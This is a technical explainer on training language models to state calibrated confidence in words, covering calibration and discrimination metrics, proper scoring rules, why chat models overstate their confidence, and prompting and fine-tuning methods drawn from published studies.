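# Training language models to express uncertainty in words

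## What does it mean for a model to state its confidence, and how is that scored?

A large language model's wrong answers read as fluently as its right ones, so readers who do not know the subject cannot easily tell which to trust. Researchers have therefore tried to train models to state how likely their answers are to be correct. Such a statement is usually called verbalized confidence.

A model asked which year the Suez Canal opened might state its confidence as a percentage ("1869, 70% confident"), a label ("1869, medium confidence") or a hedging phrase ("I think it was 1869"). The percentage is the easiest to score because it is already a number. A label has to be converted to one. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, divided the range from 0 to 1 into five equal intervals, gave each a word, and converted each word to the midpoint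 of its interval, so "medium" counted as 0.5. A hedging phrase has no set conversion, and finding out what probability readers take from "I think" requires experiments. This probably explains much of the field's preference for numbers. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, surveyed 53 publications and found that 61% of the methods used numerical confidence, while only 19% expressed doubt in the wording of the answer.

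### Why token probabilities do not settle the matter

A language model already computes probabilities, so it may seem odd to want another set in words. The model builds its output from tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far, and the software picks one. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole answer:

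p(answer) = p(token 1) × p(token 2 | token 1) × p(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

This is the probability of one exact string of words, but the same claim can be worded in many ways. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, illustrate the problem with the capital of France. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. No string gets more than 0.5, yet the probability that the model names Paris is 0.9. Now suppose the model gives "Paris" 0.5, "Rome" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The three probabilities are the same as before, and so is their entropy (0.94), which measures how spread out a distribution is. Grouping the answers by meaning lowers the entropy of the first set to 0.33 but doesn't change that of the second.

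Length is another problem because each additional token multiplies a string's probability by a factor that is almost always below 1. The probability therefore tends to shrink exponentially as the string gets longer, and a full sentence will usually score lower than a one-word answer with the same content. Some researchers compensate by averaging the log-probabilities over the tokens, which Kuhn and colleagues note has worked in practice without much theory to support it.

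Questions with several right answers cause a related difficulty. For example, Lin and colleagues asked a model to name any prime number below 208. There are 46, so a model that chose evenly among them would give each string a probability of about 2%, even though it would be certain to answer correctly.

Some of these problems can be fixed. Kuhn and colleagues sample several answers to the same question, use a smaller model to group those that imply one another, and add up the probabilities within each group. Checked against their own labels for 300 outputs, the grouping was right 92.7% of the time on one question set and 95.5% on another. But the method suits short answers. A complex claim, Lin and colleagues point out, has too many possible paraphrases to sum over, and it is too hard to define which ones count, while a system that draws on outside resources, such as a search tool, may have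 no usable probability for its output. Most of these objections are weak when the answer is a single token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option.

Confidence stated in words avoids the paraphrase problem because it is about the claim. Lin and colleagues compare this to a person who thinks a vaccine will probably work, whose confidence is about the vaccine rather than the word "vaccine". Users can also ask a model to state its confidence without technical training or access to the model's internals.

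A model's stated confidence is not guaranteed to be accurate. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2025) treats token-level and self-verbalized uncertainty as separate classes of method, and opens with an example of the latter failing. A user asks a model for the lowest temperature ever recorded in Antarctica, and the model gives a definite but false answer. When the user asks how sure it is, the model replies that it is "100% confident". The model generated the "100%" in the same way as it generated the temperature, and the only way to find out whether such numbers are reliable is to check many of them against whether the answers were correct.

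### Calibration, discrimination and their measures

The comparison requires a set of questions with known answers. For each answer i the model gives, let cᵢ be the stated confidence (0.7 for "70%") and oᵢ the outcome, 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let n be the number of answers the model gives.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often answers are right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, gave the definition that most later work uses. They wrote it for classifiers, networks that sort inputs into fixed categories, and it carries over to question answering directly:

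P(answer is right | c = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1

Of a hundred answers given at 80%, about eighty should be right. No finite test can check this at every value of p, so evaluators sort the answers into M groups, or bins, of similar confidence. For each bin Bₘ they work out acc(Bₘ), the share of answers that are right, and conf(Bₘ), the mean stated confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the two, with each bin weighted by the number of answers in it, |Bₘ|:

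ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

A calibration error of zero is best. A plot of each bin's accuracy against its average confidence, called a reliability diagram, shows the same information in more detail. A perfectly calibrated model lies on the diagonal, and an overconfident one falls below it. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width, while Lin and colleagues put equal numbers of answers in each bin and call the result mean absolute deviation, so calibration errors from different papers are not always the same quantity. Overconfident and underconfident answers in the same bin can also cancel out.

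The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier = (1/n) × Σᵢ (cᵢ − oᵢ)²

The Brier score runs from 0, for a model that is always completely certain and right, to 1, for a model that is always completely certain and wrong. A model that answers "50%" every time scores 0.25, regardless of how many of its answers are right. Some papers, including Lin et al.'s, report the score as mean squared error.

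Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Its usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The name comes from a graph, but there is an equivalent definition that is easier to hold on to. Pair every right answer with every wrong answer. Count the pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence, and count ties as half:

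AUROC = (pairs with the right answer higher + ½ × tied pairs) / (number right × number wrong)

An AUROC of 1 means that the model stated more confidence in every right answer than in any wrong one, and chance would give 0.5. AUROC depends only on how the answers rank by confidence, so it would not change if the model halved all its stated percentages.

### Ten answers, three models

Suppose three models give the same ten answers, six of them right, and differ only in the confidence they state.

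| Model | Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% on all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| B | 80% on five (four right), 40% on five (two right) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| C | 95% on all ten | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.5 |

All ten of Model A's answers fall in one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.6, so its ECE is 0. Its Brier score is (6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6²) / 10 = 0.24. Its AUROC is 0.5 because every pair of a right and a wrong answer is tied in confidence.

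Model B has two bins, and accuracy equals confidence in both, so its ECE is also 0. Its four right answers and one wrong answer at 80% contribute 4 × 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.8 to the sum of squared errors, and its two right and three wrong answers at 40% contribute 2 × 0.6² + 3 × 0.4² = 1.2. Dividing the total by 10 answers gives a Brier score of 0.20. Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives 6 × 4 = 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs, the wrong answer has it in 2, and 10 are ties, which count as half, so the AUROC is (12 + 5) / 24, or about 0.71. Model C always overstates its accuracy by 35 percentage points, which worsens its ECE and Brier score. Its AUROC is the same as Model A's because neither model varies its confidence.

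Models A and B are both perfectly calibrated on this test, but Model A's statements don't help anyone decide which of the ten answers to rely on. A model can reach an ECE of 0 just by repeating its overall accuracy after every answer.

Statisticians have long known from weather forecasting that a forecast can be calibrated without being very informative. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) give the example of forecasting Seattle's maximum temperature on the 4th of July using the historical record for that date. This forecast is calibrated by construction, but it often lacks sharpness, the concentration of the forecast on particular values. They recommend making forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated. Similarly, for classifiers, *Regularising Deep Networks with Deep Generative Models* (2019) notes that random guessing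 on a test set with equal numbers of every class gives an ECE close to 0.

The opposite mistake is to look at discrimination alone. A hypothetical Model D states 99% where Model B states 80%, and 98% where Model B states 40%. It ranks its answers in the same order as Model B, so its AUROC is also 0.71. But its ECE and Brier score are both about 0.39, and a reader who took its stated confidence at face value would be badly misled.

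The Brier score responds to both faults, but it also depends on how often the model is right. A model that is right 90% of the time and always states "90%" gets 0.09, far better than Model B, even though it has no discrimination. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only on exactly the same set of cases, since otherwise differences in difficulty can be mistaken for differences in skill. For language models, even using the same questions may not be enough, because two models can give different answers to them. Accuracy therefore needs to be reported alongside the confidence scores.

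### Proper scoring rules

Training pushes a model towards whatever output scores best, so some quirks that are acceptable in a score used only for evaluation become a problem when the score is a training target. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, described the human version of this problem. He complained that weather forecasters could improve their marks by "playing the system", that is, by forecasting something other than what they expected to happen, and he wanted a score that prevented this.

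Gneiting and Raftery write S(P, Q) for the expected reward for reporting the forecast P when the forecaster believes Q. A scoring rule is proper if S(Q, Q) ≥ S(P, Q) for all P and Q, so that no other forecast has a higher expected reward than the honest one. It is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when P = Q, so that every other forecast has a lower expected reward.

The Brier score is strictly proper (with the sign reversed, since it is a penalty and lower is better). Suppose an answer has a true probability p of being right and the model states c. The expected penalty is:

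E[(c − o)²] = p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²

= (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The term p(1 − p) does not depend on c, and (c − p)² is zero only when c = p. So a model gets the best expected score by stating the true probability.

Scoring rules that look as sensible as the Brier score can still reward overconfidence. If the penalty is the absolute difference |c − o| instead of the squared difference, its expected value is p(1 − c) + (1 − p)c. With p = 0.7, the expected penalty is 0.42 for the honest report of 70% but only 0.30 for a report of 100%. Training on this penalty would teach a model to state complete certainty about anything more likely than not. Under the Brier score, the expected penalties for the same two reports are 0.21 and 0.30, so the honest report scores better.

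The second line of the derivation also explains the scores in the table above. Among answers that share one stated confidence, the Brier score is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy plus accuracy × (1 − accuracy). Model C's 0.36 is 0.35² plus 0.24. Model A has no gap, so its score is 0.24, and further calibration cannot lower it. Model B scores 0.20 because it separates the answers into a more reliable half and a less reliable half. A good Brier score therefore requires both calibration and discrimination, so a model can score poorly without being miscalibrated. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (2019) makes this point about expected scores in general.

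ECE, by contrast, is not a proper scoring rule, and Lin and colleagues say the same of their own binned measure. If Model B stated 60% confidence in every answer, its ECE would still be 0. Optimizing for ECE therefore gives a model no incentive to state higher confidence in the answers it is more likely to get right.

Brier's rule is one of many strictly proper scoring rules. Gneiting and Raftery show that, under mild conditions, every strictly convex function yields one. The best-known alternative to Brier's is the logarithmic score, which gives log(c) for a right answer and log(1 − c) for a wrong one. It has no lower limit, so a wrong answer at 100% confidence scores minus infinity.

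Brier's original formula adds the squared errors for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so its scores run from 0 to 2 and are twice those of the modern formula. In his example of ten actual forecasts, it rained on three occasions and the forecaster scored 0.19. Stating a 30% chance of rain every time would have been perfectly calibrated but scored worse, at 0.42.

### Two ways to train

Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) list supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning among the standard ways to adapt a general-purpose model to a particular use in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*. Both can be used to teach a model to state its confidence.

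Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on examples, each pairing an input with the output the model should give. An algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make that output more probable. Here the input is typically a question with the model's own answer, and the output is a confidence target such as "61%". The model will learn any errors in these targets, and accurate targets are hard to find because nobody can look up the chance that a particular model gets a particular question right. Lin and colleagues used the model's accuracy on similar questions as a stand-in. Ulmer and colleagues list other sources, including token probabilities and the consistency of the model's answers over repeated attempts.

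In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answer and confidence rather than copying an example. A program compares the answer with the known solution and calculates a reward, and the algorithm makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. If the reward is simply 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, stating "95%" or "30%" next to the same answer earns the same reward, so training doesn't favour either. The confidence statement can instead be given a reward of 1 − (c − o)², where c is the stated confidence and o is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer at 90% then earns 0.99 and a wrong one at 90% earns 0.19. For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the probability that the answer is right. Lin and colleagues considered reinforcement learning with a proper scoring rule more principled and flexible than supervised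 fine-tuning, but chose supervised fine-tuning because it was easier to run through OpenAI's interface.

### Stating doubt or declining to answer

A developer can also train the model to withhold answers that are likely to be wrong, which researchers call abstention. With abstention, someone other than the reader chooses how confident the model must be to answer, whereas a stated confidence lets the reader decide which answers to use. Someone with a lot at stake could accept the five answers that Model B gave with 80% confidence and check the other five independently. Someone playing a pub quiz would do better to use all ten, since two of the less confident five are correct. If Model B had declined to answer whenever its confidence was below 50%, the reader would not have seen those two correct answers.

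Mielke, Szlam and colleagues (2020) drew this contrast in *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration*. Earlier work had trained question-answering models to abstain when they were likely to be wrong. Mielke and colleagues wanted a chatbot that would still answer but warn the user that it might be wrong, as in "I'm not sure, but my guess is Los Angeles". The boundary is blurry in actual text. Their annotators sorted replies into those that admitted ignorance, expressed uncertainty or were confident, and were inconsistent in separating the first two, partly because so many replies took the form "I don't know, but I know that…". The chatbot was set to produce at least 20 tokens per reply, which encouraged this form by ruling out a bare "I don't know".

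They called a model linguistically calibrated when the doubt or confidence in its wording matches the likelihood that its reply is correct. (Later work on long texts defines the term by what a reader comes to believe.) Their paper first circulated in December 2020 and was published in 2022. Also in 2022, Lin and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to state its confidence on arithmetic questions. To their knowledge, this was the first demonstration of a model expressing calibrated uncertainty about its own answers in natural language. They credited the writer Gwern Branwen with getting GPT-3 to state its uncertainty on trivia questions in 2020, using only instructions and examples in the prompt.

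Ulmer and colleagues trace the field's growth to these two papers. But in 78% of the works they surveyed, researchers only prompted the model for its confidence, without training it further; 14% used supervised fine-tuning, and only a few recent ones used reinforcement learning.

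## Why do models overstate their confidence before this training?

When asked for its confidence, a model usually gives a high number, whether or not its answer is right. Two early studies of the problem reached rather different conclusions. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested five chat models, including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 2, on about 2,800 questions covering trivia, school science and common misconceptions (the last from TruthfulQA). For each model, it compared the percentage the model stated with how often the model gave its most common answer when asked ten times. The stated percentage was usually better calibrated. On trivia, GPT-4's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.024 for stated confidence and 0.078 for repeated sampling. On TruthfulQA the figures were 0.35 and 0.45, so stated confidence was still better, but it was badly calibrated.

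In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) tested five models on eight sets of questions, in subjects such as arithmetic, law and business ethics. Most of the confidence levels the models stated were between 80% and 100%, typically in multiples of five. The average ECE ranged from 0.52 for GPT-3 to 0.18 for GPT-4, and even GPT-4 had an average AUROC of only 0.63.

I think the two sets of results are compatible.

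A model that almost always states 90% confidence or more will look well calibrated on sets of questions it mostly gets right and overconfident on harder ones. When Xiong and colleagues had GPT-4 reason step by step through school maths problems, it got 93.6% of them right and stated 100% confidence every time. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was fairly low, at 0.064, but its confidence couldn't be used to tell which answers were wrong because it was the same for all of them.

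Newer models show the same pattern. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten responses per question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B, three small open models, on a set of maths problems. Fewer than 5% of all responses came with a confidence below 50%, and wrong answers clustered at high values too. (This also hampers reinforcement learning, which can only reward values that the model actually produces.)

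Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, registered predictions before running a similar test on seven small chat models, most of them from 2024. Cacioli predicted that the models would, on average, state at least 95% confidence in more than 60% of their answers to 524 trivia questions. They did so in 91.7% of answers, although five of the models got only 59–76% of the questions right. Two models never went below 50% confidence in over 500 answers. With so many answers tied at the same confidence, AUROC ranged from 0.53 to 0.68. Average confidence across the seven models still tracked the difficulty of the questions, with a correlation of 0.50. Cacioli takes this to mean that the models have some information about difficulty that simply asking for a percentage mostly fails to elicit.

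Large commercial models do somewhat better. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on general knowledge, school maths and TruthfulQA. GPT-5.2 had the lowest ECE, at 0.08, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had 0.15. But for every model, the three most common values made up at least 78% of its confidence statements. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100% on 68% of the questions, and only 79% of those answers were right. GPT-5.2 most often stated 95%, and 85% of those answers were right. Dai and Wang also report an AUROC of 0.79 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is hard to reconcile with their other figures, because the answers it gave 100% confidence were right barely more often than its answers overall (79% against 78%).

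### Imitation of human writing

One possible cause is that models copy the way people write about confidence. People mostly write down claims they believe, so high percentages may be more common in the training text than low ones. A model that learned this pattern would often state 95%, however little it knew about the question. Xiong and colleagues suggest that imitation may explain the round, high numbers they observed, but they did not test this explanation. The numbers resemble patterns that earlier researchers had found in training text.

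Dai and Wang provide some indirect evidence by asking the same models to state confidence on unusual scales, such as 0 to 73. Multiples of five made up 71–83% of the responses, depending on the model, though they are only about a fifth of the whole numbers on that scale. When the scale ran from 60 to 100, the models' answers stayed close to the top. So the models favour certain familiar numbers, regardless of what those numbers mean on the scale. These results don't establish where the preference came from, because Dai and Wang did not vary the training text. A preference for round numbers also can't explain why models choose 95 rather than 45.

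A more direct test would use a base model, which has been trained only to predict text and not to act as a chatbot. Getting a base model to state its confidence can be difficult. Cacioli dropped one hypothesis before registering the study because the base version of Llama 3 8B did not state any confidence when given a question to continue from.

### Reward models that prefer confident answers

There is better evidence for a second cause, which arises when developers turn a base model into a chatbot. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose which of two replies they prefer, and a separate reward model learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the chatbot to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model gives higher scores to replies that sound confident, this training will make the chatbot express more confidence.

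Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models favour replies that state high confidence. They added a high confidence score (7 to 10) to one copy of a reply and a low score (0 to 3) to another. The reward models consistently favoured the high-confidence copy, even when the reply was the worse one of its original pair and low confidence would have been more appropriate.

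To test whether the bias affects the chatbots, Leng and colleagues retrained the reward model to prefer high confidence on good replies and low confidence on bad ones. They then trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B once with the original reward model and once with the corrected one, using the same prompts, some of which asked for a confidence score. When the chatbots answered without step-by-step reasoning, the corrected reward model lowered ECE on all six test sets for both chatbots. On commonsense questions, Llama's ECE was 0.22 with the original reward model and 0.12 with the corrected one. This is the strongest causal evidence for any of the proposed explanations, because each chatbot's two runs differed only in the reward model.

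Still, biased reward models can't be the whole explanation, because Llama was already extremely overconfident before any training on human preferences. When it answered school maths problems without showing its working, it got 12% right and had an ECE of 0.86, which puts its average stated confidence somewhere near 98%. Ordinary preference training, with no prompts about confidence, did not consistently make its calibration worse. In Leng and colleagues' results for Llama's direct answers, ECE fell on four of the six question sets, although they describe the training's effect as a degradation. Llama's accuracy rose on all four, which would narrow the gap between confidence and accuracy even if its stated confidence had stayed the same.

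The correction also did little to make Llama's confidence a better guide to which answers were right. With the corrected reward model, its confidence was lower on average, but its AUROC on direct answers was still only 0.49 to 0.61.

### Rewards and benchmarks that make guessing free

Developers also train models on problems with checkable answers, often rewarding only correct answers. If a model has a 10% chance of getting a question right, guessing earns an expected reward of 0.1, while replying "I don't know" earns 0. A wrong guess also earns 0, so guessing never earns less than declining to answer.

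Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that benchmarks create the same incentive for the whole field. They compare models to students who bluff in an exam that gives no marks for a blank. If two models are identical except that one admits when it is unsure and the other always guesses, the one that guesses will score higher on any test that only counts right answers. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but its marking scheme might still rank an admission of ignorance below a reply containing false claims. Developers want high scores on these benchmarks, so they have a reason to keep models that guess.

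Their proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the test instructions and penalize wrong answers by t/(1 − t) points. A right answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected score for giving it is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t. A wrong answer loses 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% (although the paper gives 2), and 9 points at 90%. Other researchers have since derived training rewards from similar penalties.

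The mathematics is sound, but Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmark scoring causes overconfidence without training models under different scoring schemes to test the claim. They do reproduce an OpenAI chart in which GPT-4's probabilities for the options of multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning and matched it less closely afterwards. That fits their account, but the chart shows token probabilities rather than stated confidence, and a before-and-after comparison cannot isolate the effect of the scoring.

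Rewarding only correctness explains why a model would answer "1869" instead of "I don't know", but not why it would add "95% confident", since the reward doesn't depend on the stated percentage. Such a reward probably preserves overconfidence more than it creates it, because it doesn't correct habits the model picked up from its training text or from a biased reward model.

### How far better prompts go

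Some of this overconfidence disappears when researchers change the prompt. Psychologists have found that people become less overconfident after considering alternatives to their first answer. Tian and colleagues applied this idea to ChatGPT by asking for its four best guesses, with a probability for each, and taking the guess it rated most probable as its answer. ECE fell from 0.23 to 0.07 on the science questions and from 0.39 to 0.20 on TruthfulQA. Asking the model to reason step by step before stating its confidence did not improve calibration.

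Xiong and colleagues tried five prompting strategies and found none that was best across all models and subjects. The prompts often lowered ECE, but AUROC stayed close to chance. Sampling worked better. When they asked GPT-3.5 each question five times and used the agreement among its answers as the confidence, the average AUROC was 0.73, compared with 0.56 for the percentage it stated after step-by-step reasoning. But this requires five times as many responses, and the researchers calculate the confidence instead of having the model state it.

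Changing the numerical scale for reporting confidence brings only a small gain. Dai and Wang compared five scales and got the best results from 0 to 20. Their main measure was the share of the available information about correctness that a model's confidence captures, with 1 as the ideal. It rose from 0.92 on the usual 0–100 scale to 0.95 for GPT-5.2, and from 0.74 to 0.79 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When Cacioli instead offered the small models ten verbal labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", the accuracy of five of the seven fell below 5%, apparently because the instructions interfered with answering the question. That may be a problem with this prompt rather than with labels in general.

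The largest improvement came from asking for a full probability distribution. In *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, Wang, Ma and Liu (2025) told models to list all the possible answers and give them probabilities that add up to 100%. For open-ended questions, the list included "None of the above" for answers the model had not listed. Because the probabilities must add up to 100%, a model that gives 40% to one answer can give at most 60% to any other. Without this requirement, GPT-4.1's expected calibration error (ECE) on open-ended questions was 0.18 instead of 0.10. The table compares ECE on the open-ended questions for three ways of asking.

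| Model | One answer, one percentage | Two guesses | Full distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

The full distribution helped every model, but Qwen3-4B remained badly overconfident. Discrimination improved less than calibration. GPT-4.1's AUROC on these questions rose only from 0.68 to 0.72. The method also works less well when the possible answers are hard to anticipate.

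Training can make up some of the difference. After reinforcement learning with a reward for calibration, Qwen3-4B's AUROC on the open-ended questions was about 0.75 with either the full distribution or a single percentage, but its ECE was 0.09 with the full distribution and 0.25 with a single percentage. The way of asking still affected calibration after training, and Wang, Ma and Liu suggest that models have difficulty finding the best way to reason about their confidence through reinforcement learning alone.

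## How can a model learn confidence from labelled examples?

Supervised fine-tuning needs a confidence target for every training example. An answer key shows only whether an answer is right, so the developer has to estimate the model's chance of being right from something else. Methods differ mainly in what they base this estimate on.

### A separate predictor of correctness

Mielke and colleagues used a second network to estimate confidence. Their chatbot was the 2.7-billion-parameter version of BlenderBot, which Facebook had tuned for friendly conversation rather than for facts. Asked whether a kilogram of feathers or of stone was heavier, it replied, "Feathers, because they are heavier than a kilogram of any other material." It got only 4.8% of a set of trivia questions right. It answered 29% of the questions confidently, and 14% of those answers were right.

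The second network reads the chatbot's internal representations and outputs a probability that the answer is correct. It needs only right-or-wrong labels, because a classifier trained on many of them learns how often each kind of answer is right. Mielke and colleagues found that the network could predict correctness well from the question alone, before the chatbot had answered.

They then fine-tuned the chatbot to rewrite its own answers at a requested level of confidence. This required many replies labelled by how confident they sounded, so they labelled 2,000 by hand and trained a classifier to label the rest. About 90% of the replies it labelled as confident did sound confident, and it identified 97% of all the confident replies. During fine-tuning, a control token (a special marker in the input) indicated which level to use. In the finished system, the predictor's probability determines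 the control token, so the chatbot expresses doubt when its answer is probably wrong.

Mielke and colleagues report that this made the chatbot's expressed confidence match its correctness much more closely. But the chatbot has only learned to follow an instruction about how confident to sound. The predictor still has to run alongside it to estimate whether each answer is correct.

### GPT-3 and arithmetic

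Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to state the probability that its answer was correct. They chose arithmetic because a program can generate endless questions and because GPT-3's accuracy varied widely between types of question. Its strengths also differ from people's, so it could not succeed by copying how people express doubt. Their test suite, CalibratedMath, has 21 tasks, such as addition, rounding and finding remainders. They divided these into sub-tasks by the number of digits and the way the numbers were written, with 24 sub-tasks for addition alone.

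Lin and colleagues built a training set of questions on addition, subtraction, rounding and simple number sequences. They took 100 questions from each of roughly a hundred sub-tasks, recorded GPT-3's answers, and used its accuracy on each sub-task as the confidence target. If GPT-3 got 61% of a sub-task's questions right, every answer in that sub-task received the target "61%", whether it was right or wrong. This gave them about 10,000 examples. In a second version, they replaced the percentages with five verbal labels.

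They acknowledged that these targets are crude. For example, "10 × 10 = 100" might get a low target because GPT-3 gets most two-digit multiplications wrong.

The crudeness of the targets also affects how long training should last. Suppose GPT-3 answers two questions from a sub-task and gets one right, so both answers have a target of 50%. A model that stated 100% for the right answer and 0% for the wrong one would have a perfect Brier score, but further training would pull both numbers towards 50%. Lin and colleagues therefore tracked the squared error on individual training answers. They ended training after about 2,700 examples, when this error had stopped falling, even though the model was still getting closer to its targets.

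Lin and colleagues tested GPT-3 on two sets of questions unlike those in training. The "multi-answer" set has questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 100. GPT-3's median accuracy was 65% on these, compared with 21% on the training tasks. The "multiply-divide" set was somewhat harder than the training set. For comparison, they also scored a constant guess, giving every answer the same percentage, the one that did best on the training set.

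The table gives squared error and then calibration error, both multiplied by 100, so a squared error of 22.0 is a Brier score of 0.22. Lower values are better for both measures.

| Source of the confidence | Multi-answer | Multiply-divide |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 trained to state percentages | 22.0 / 16.4 | 15.5 / 19.0 |
| GPT-3 trained to state one of five labels | 29.0 / 24.0 | 12.7 / 10.6 |
| Constant guess | 34.1 / 31.1 | 15.3 / 8.5 |
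| Token probability of the answer, no training | 37.4 / 33.7 | 10.4 / 9.4 |
| Token probability of "True" after the answer, trained | 33.7 / 38.4 | 11.7 / 7.1 |
| Simple heuristics | 29.7 / 31.2 | 17.7 / 18.5 |
| Linear classifier on GPT-3's embeddings | 31.2 / 30.1 | 14.0 / 14.2 |

The paper's main results for its trained model come from the model that states percentages, but when the paper compares its trained model with heuristics, it uses figures that match the five-label model. Below, "the trained model" means the one that states percentages.

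On the multi-answer questions, the trained model did far better than the constant guess. Its stated confidence rose because these questions were easier, but not by enough, so it was still underconfident. On multiplication and division, its squared error was no better than the constant guess's, and its calibration error was more than twice as high. GPT-3's token probabilities, without this training, had a lower squared error there than both the trained model and the constant guess, but a slightly higher calibration error than the constant guess.

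The constant guess is also a weak baseline on the multi-answer set, because it was fixed at a level that suited the training questions. Its two scores imply that it stated about 26%, while GPT-3 was right about 58% of the time. A constant guess of 58% would have had a squared error of 24.4, not much worse than the trained model's 22.0. But nobody would have known to guess 58% in advance, so the trained model's adjustment to easier questions is still a real result.

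Swapping the training set weakened the results further. After training on multiplication and division, the model had a squared error of 36.3 on the multi-answer questions, compared with 40.1 for a constant guess. Lin and colleagues attribute this partly to the training targets, because few sub-tasks in the new training set had an accuracy above 50%, whereas most of the multi-answer tasks did. They also suspect that the trained model states only percentages that appeared in its training examples, which would have left it few high percentages to use.

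Lin and colleagues tested whether GPT-3 had learned only simple heuristics, such as that long numbers are hard. They trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to predict the same targets from the number of digits, the operation and the number format. Its squared error was higher than that of both trained versions of GPT-3 on both test sets, so these heuristics can't fully explain the results. The evidence is less clear for multiplication and division, where the percentage model's calibration error (19.0) was about the same as the heuristics' (18.5).

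Lin and colleagues think GPT-3 already represented something about its chance of being right, and that training taught it to report this. Their best evidence comes from an experiment without fine-tuning. For each test question, they put up to 50 randomly chosen training examples in the prompt. GPT-3's calibration began to improve at 25 examples, and at 50 it was close to that of the fine-tuned model. Fifty examples cover only a fraction of the sub-tasks, so GPT-3 could hardly have learned from them how difficult each type of question was. The comparison slightly favours prompting, though, because Lin and colleagues averaged GPT-3's five most probable confidence tokens in this experiment but took only the most probable one from the fine-tuned model.

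They also trained a linear classifier to predict correctness from GPT-3's embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text. It did fairly well on multiplication and division but not on the multi-answer questions, and they call the evidence tentative.

The wording of the labels made almost no difference. Lin and colleagues first used "lowest", "low", "medium", "high" and "highest", then replaced them with "john", "sam", "matt", "dan" and "tom". The names worked very slightly better, so they used the names for the five-label results in the table. GPT-3 evidently learned what each label meant from the examples, without help from the ordinary meanings of "low" and "high".

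### Seven right answers out of ten

Outside arithmetic, questions rarely come in groups of known difficulty. In *ConfTuner*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that a group average is a good target only if the questions in the group are equivalent. Many later methods therefore have the model answer the same question several times.

Suppose a model answers a question ten times and gets it right seven times. One option is to use the success rate, so that all ten answers get a target of 0.7. Another is to use individual correctness, which gives 1 to the right answers and 0 to the wrong ones. Wang and colleagues combine the two:

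target = λ × success rate + (1 − λ) × correctness

With λ = 0.5, the right answers get 0.85 and the wrong ones get 0.35. Wang and colleagues devised this mix to prepare models for reinforcement learning, but they also compared the three targets using supervised fine-tuning alone. They trained Qwen3-8B on each and averaged the results over eight sets of maths questions.

| Target | Seven right answers | Three wrong answers | AUROC after training | Brier score after training |
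|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| Individual correctness | 1 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Equal mix | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.18 |

A model trained on its success rate learns how hard a question is for it, but not which of its answers to that question are more likely to be right. If seven of its ten attempts are correct, the confidence target is 0.7 for every attempt, even one with an obvious slip.

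Labelling each answer by whether it was correct keeps that difference, but the labels are very noisy and are always 0% or 100%, never anything in between. Ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model how often each target follows a given kind of input. If a model is right 70% of the time but can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones, it will learn to give "100%" a probability of 0.7 and "0%" a probability of 0.3. Software that always picks the most probable token will then print "100%" every time.

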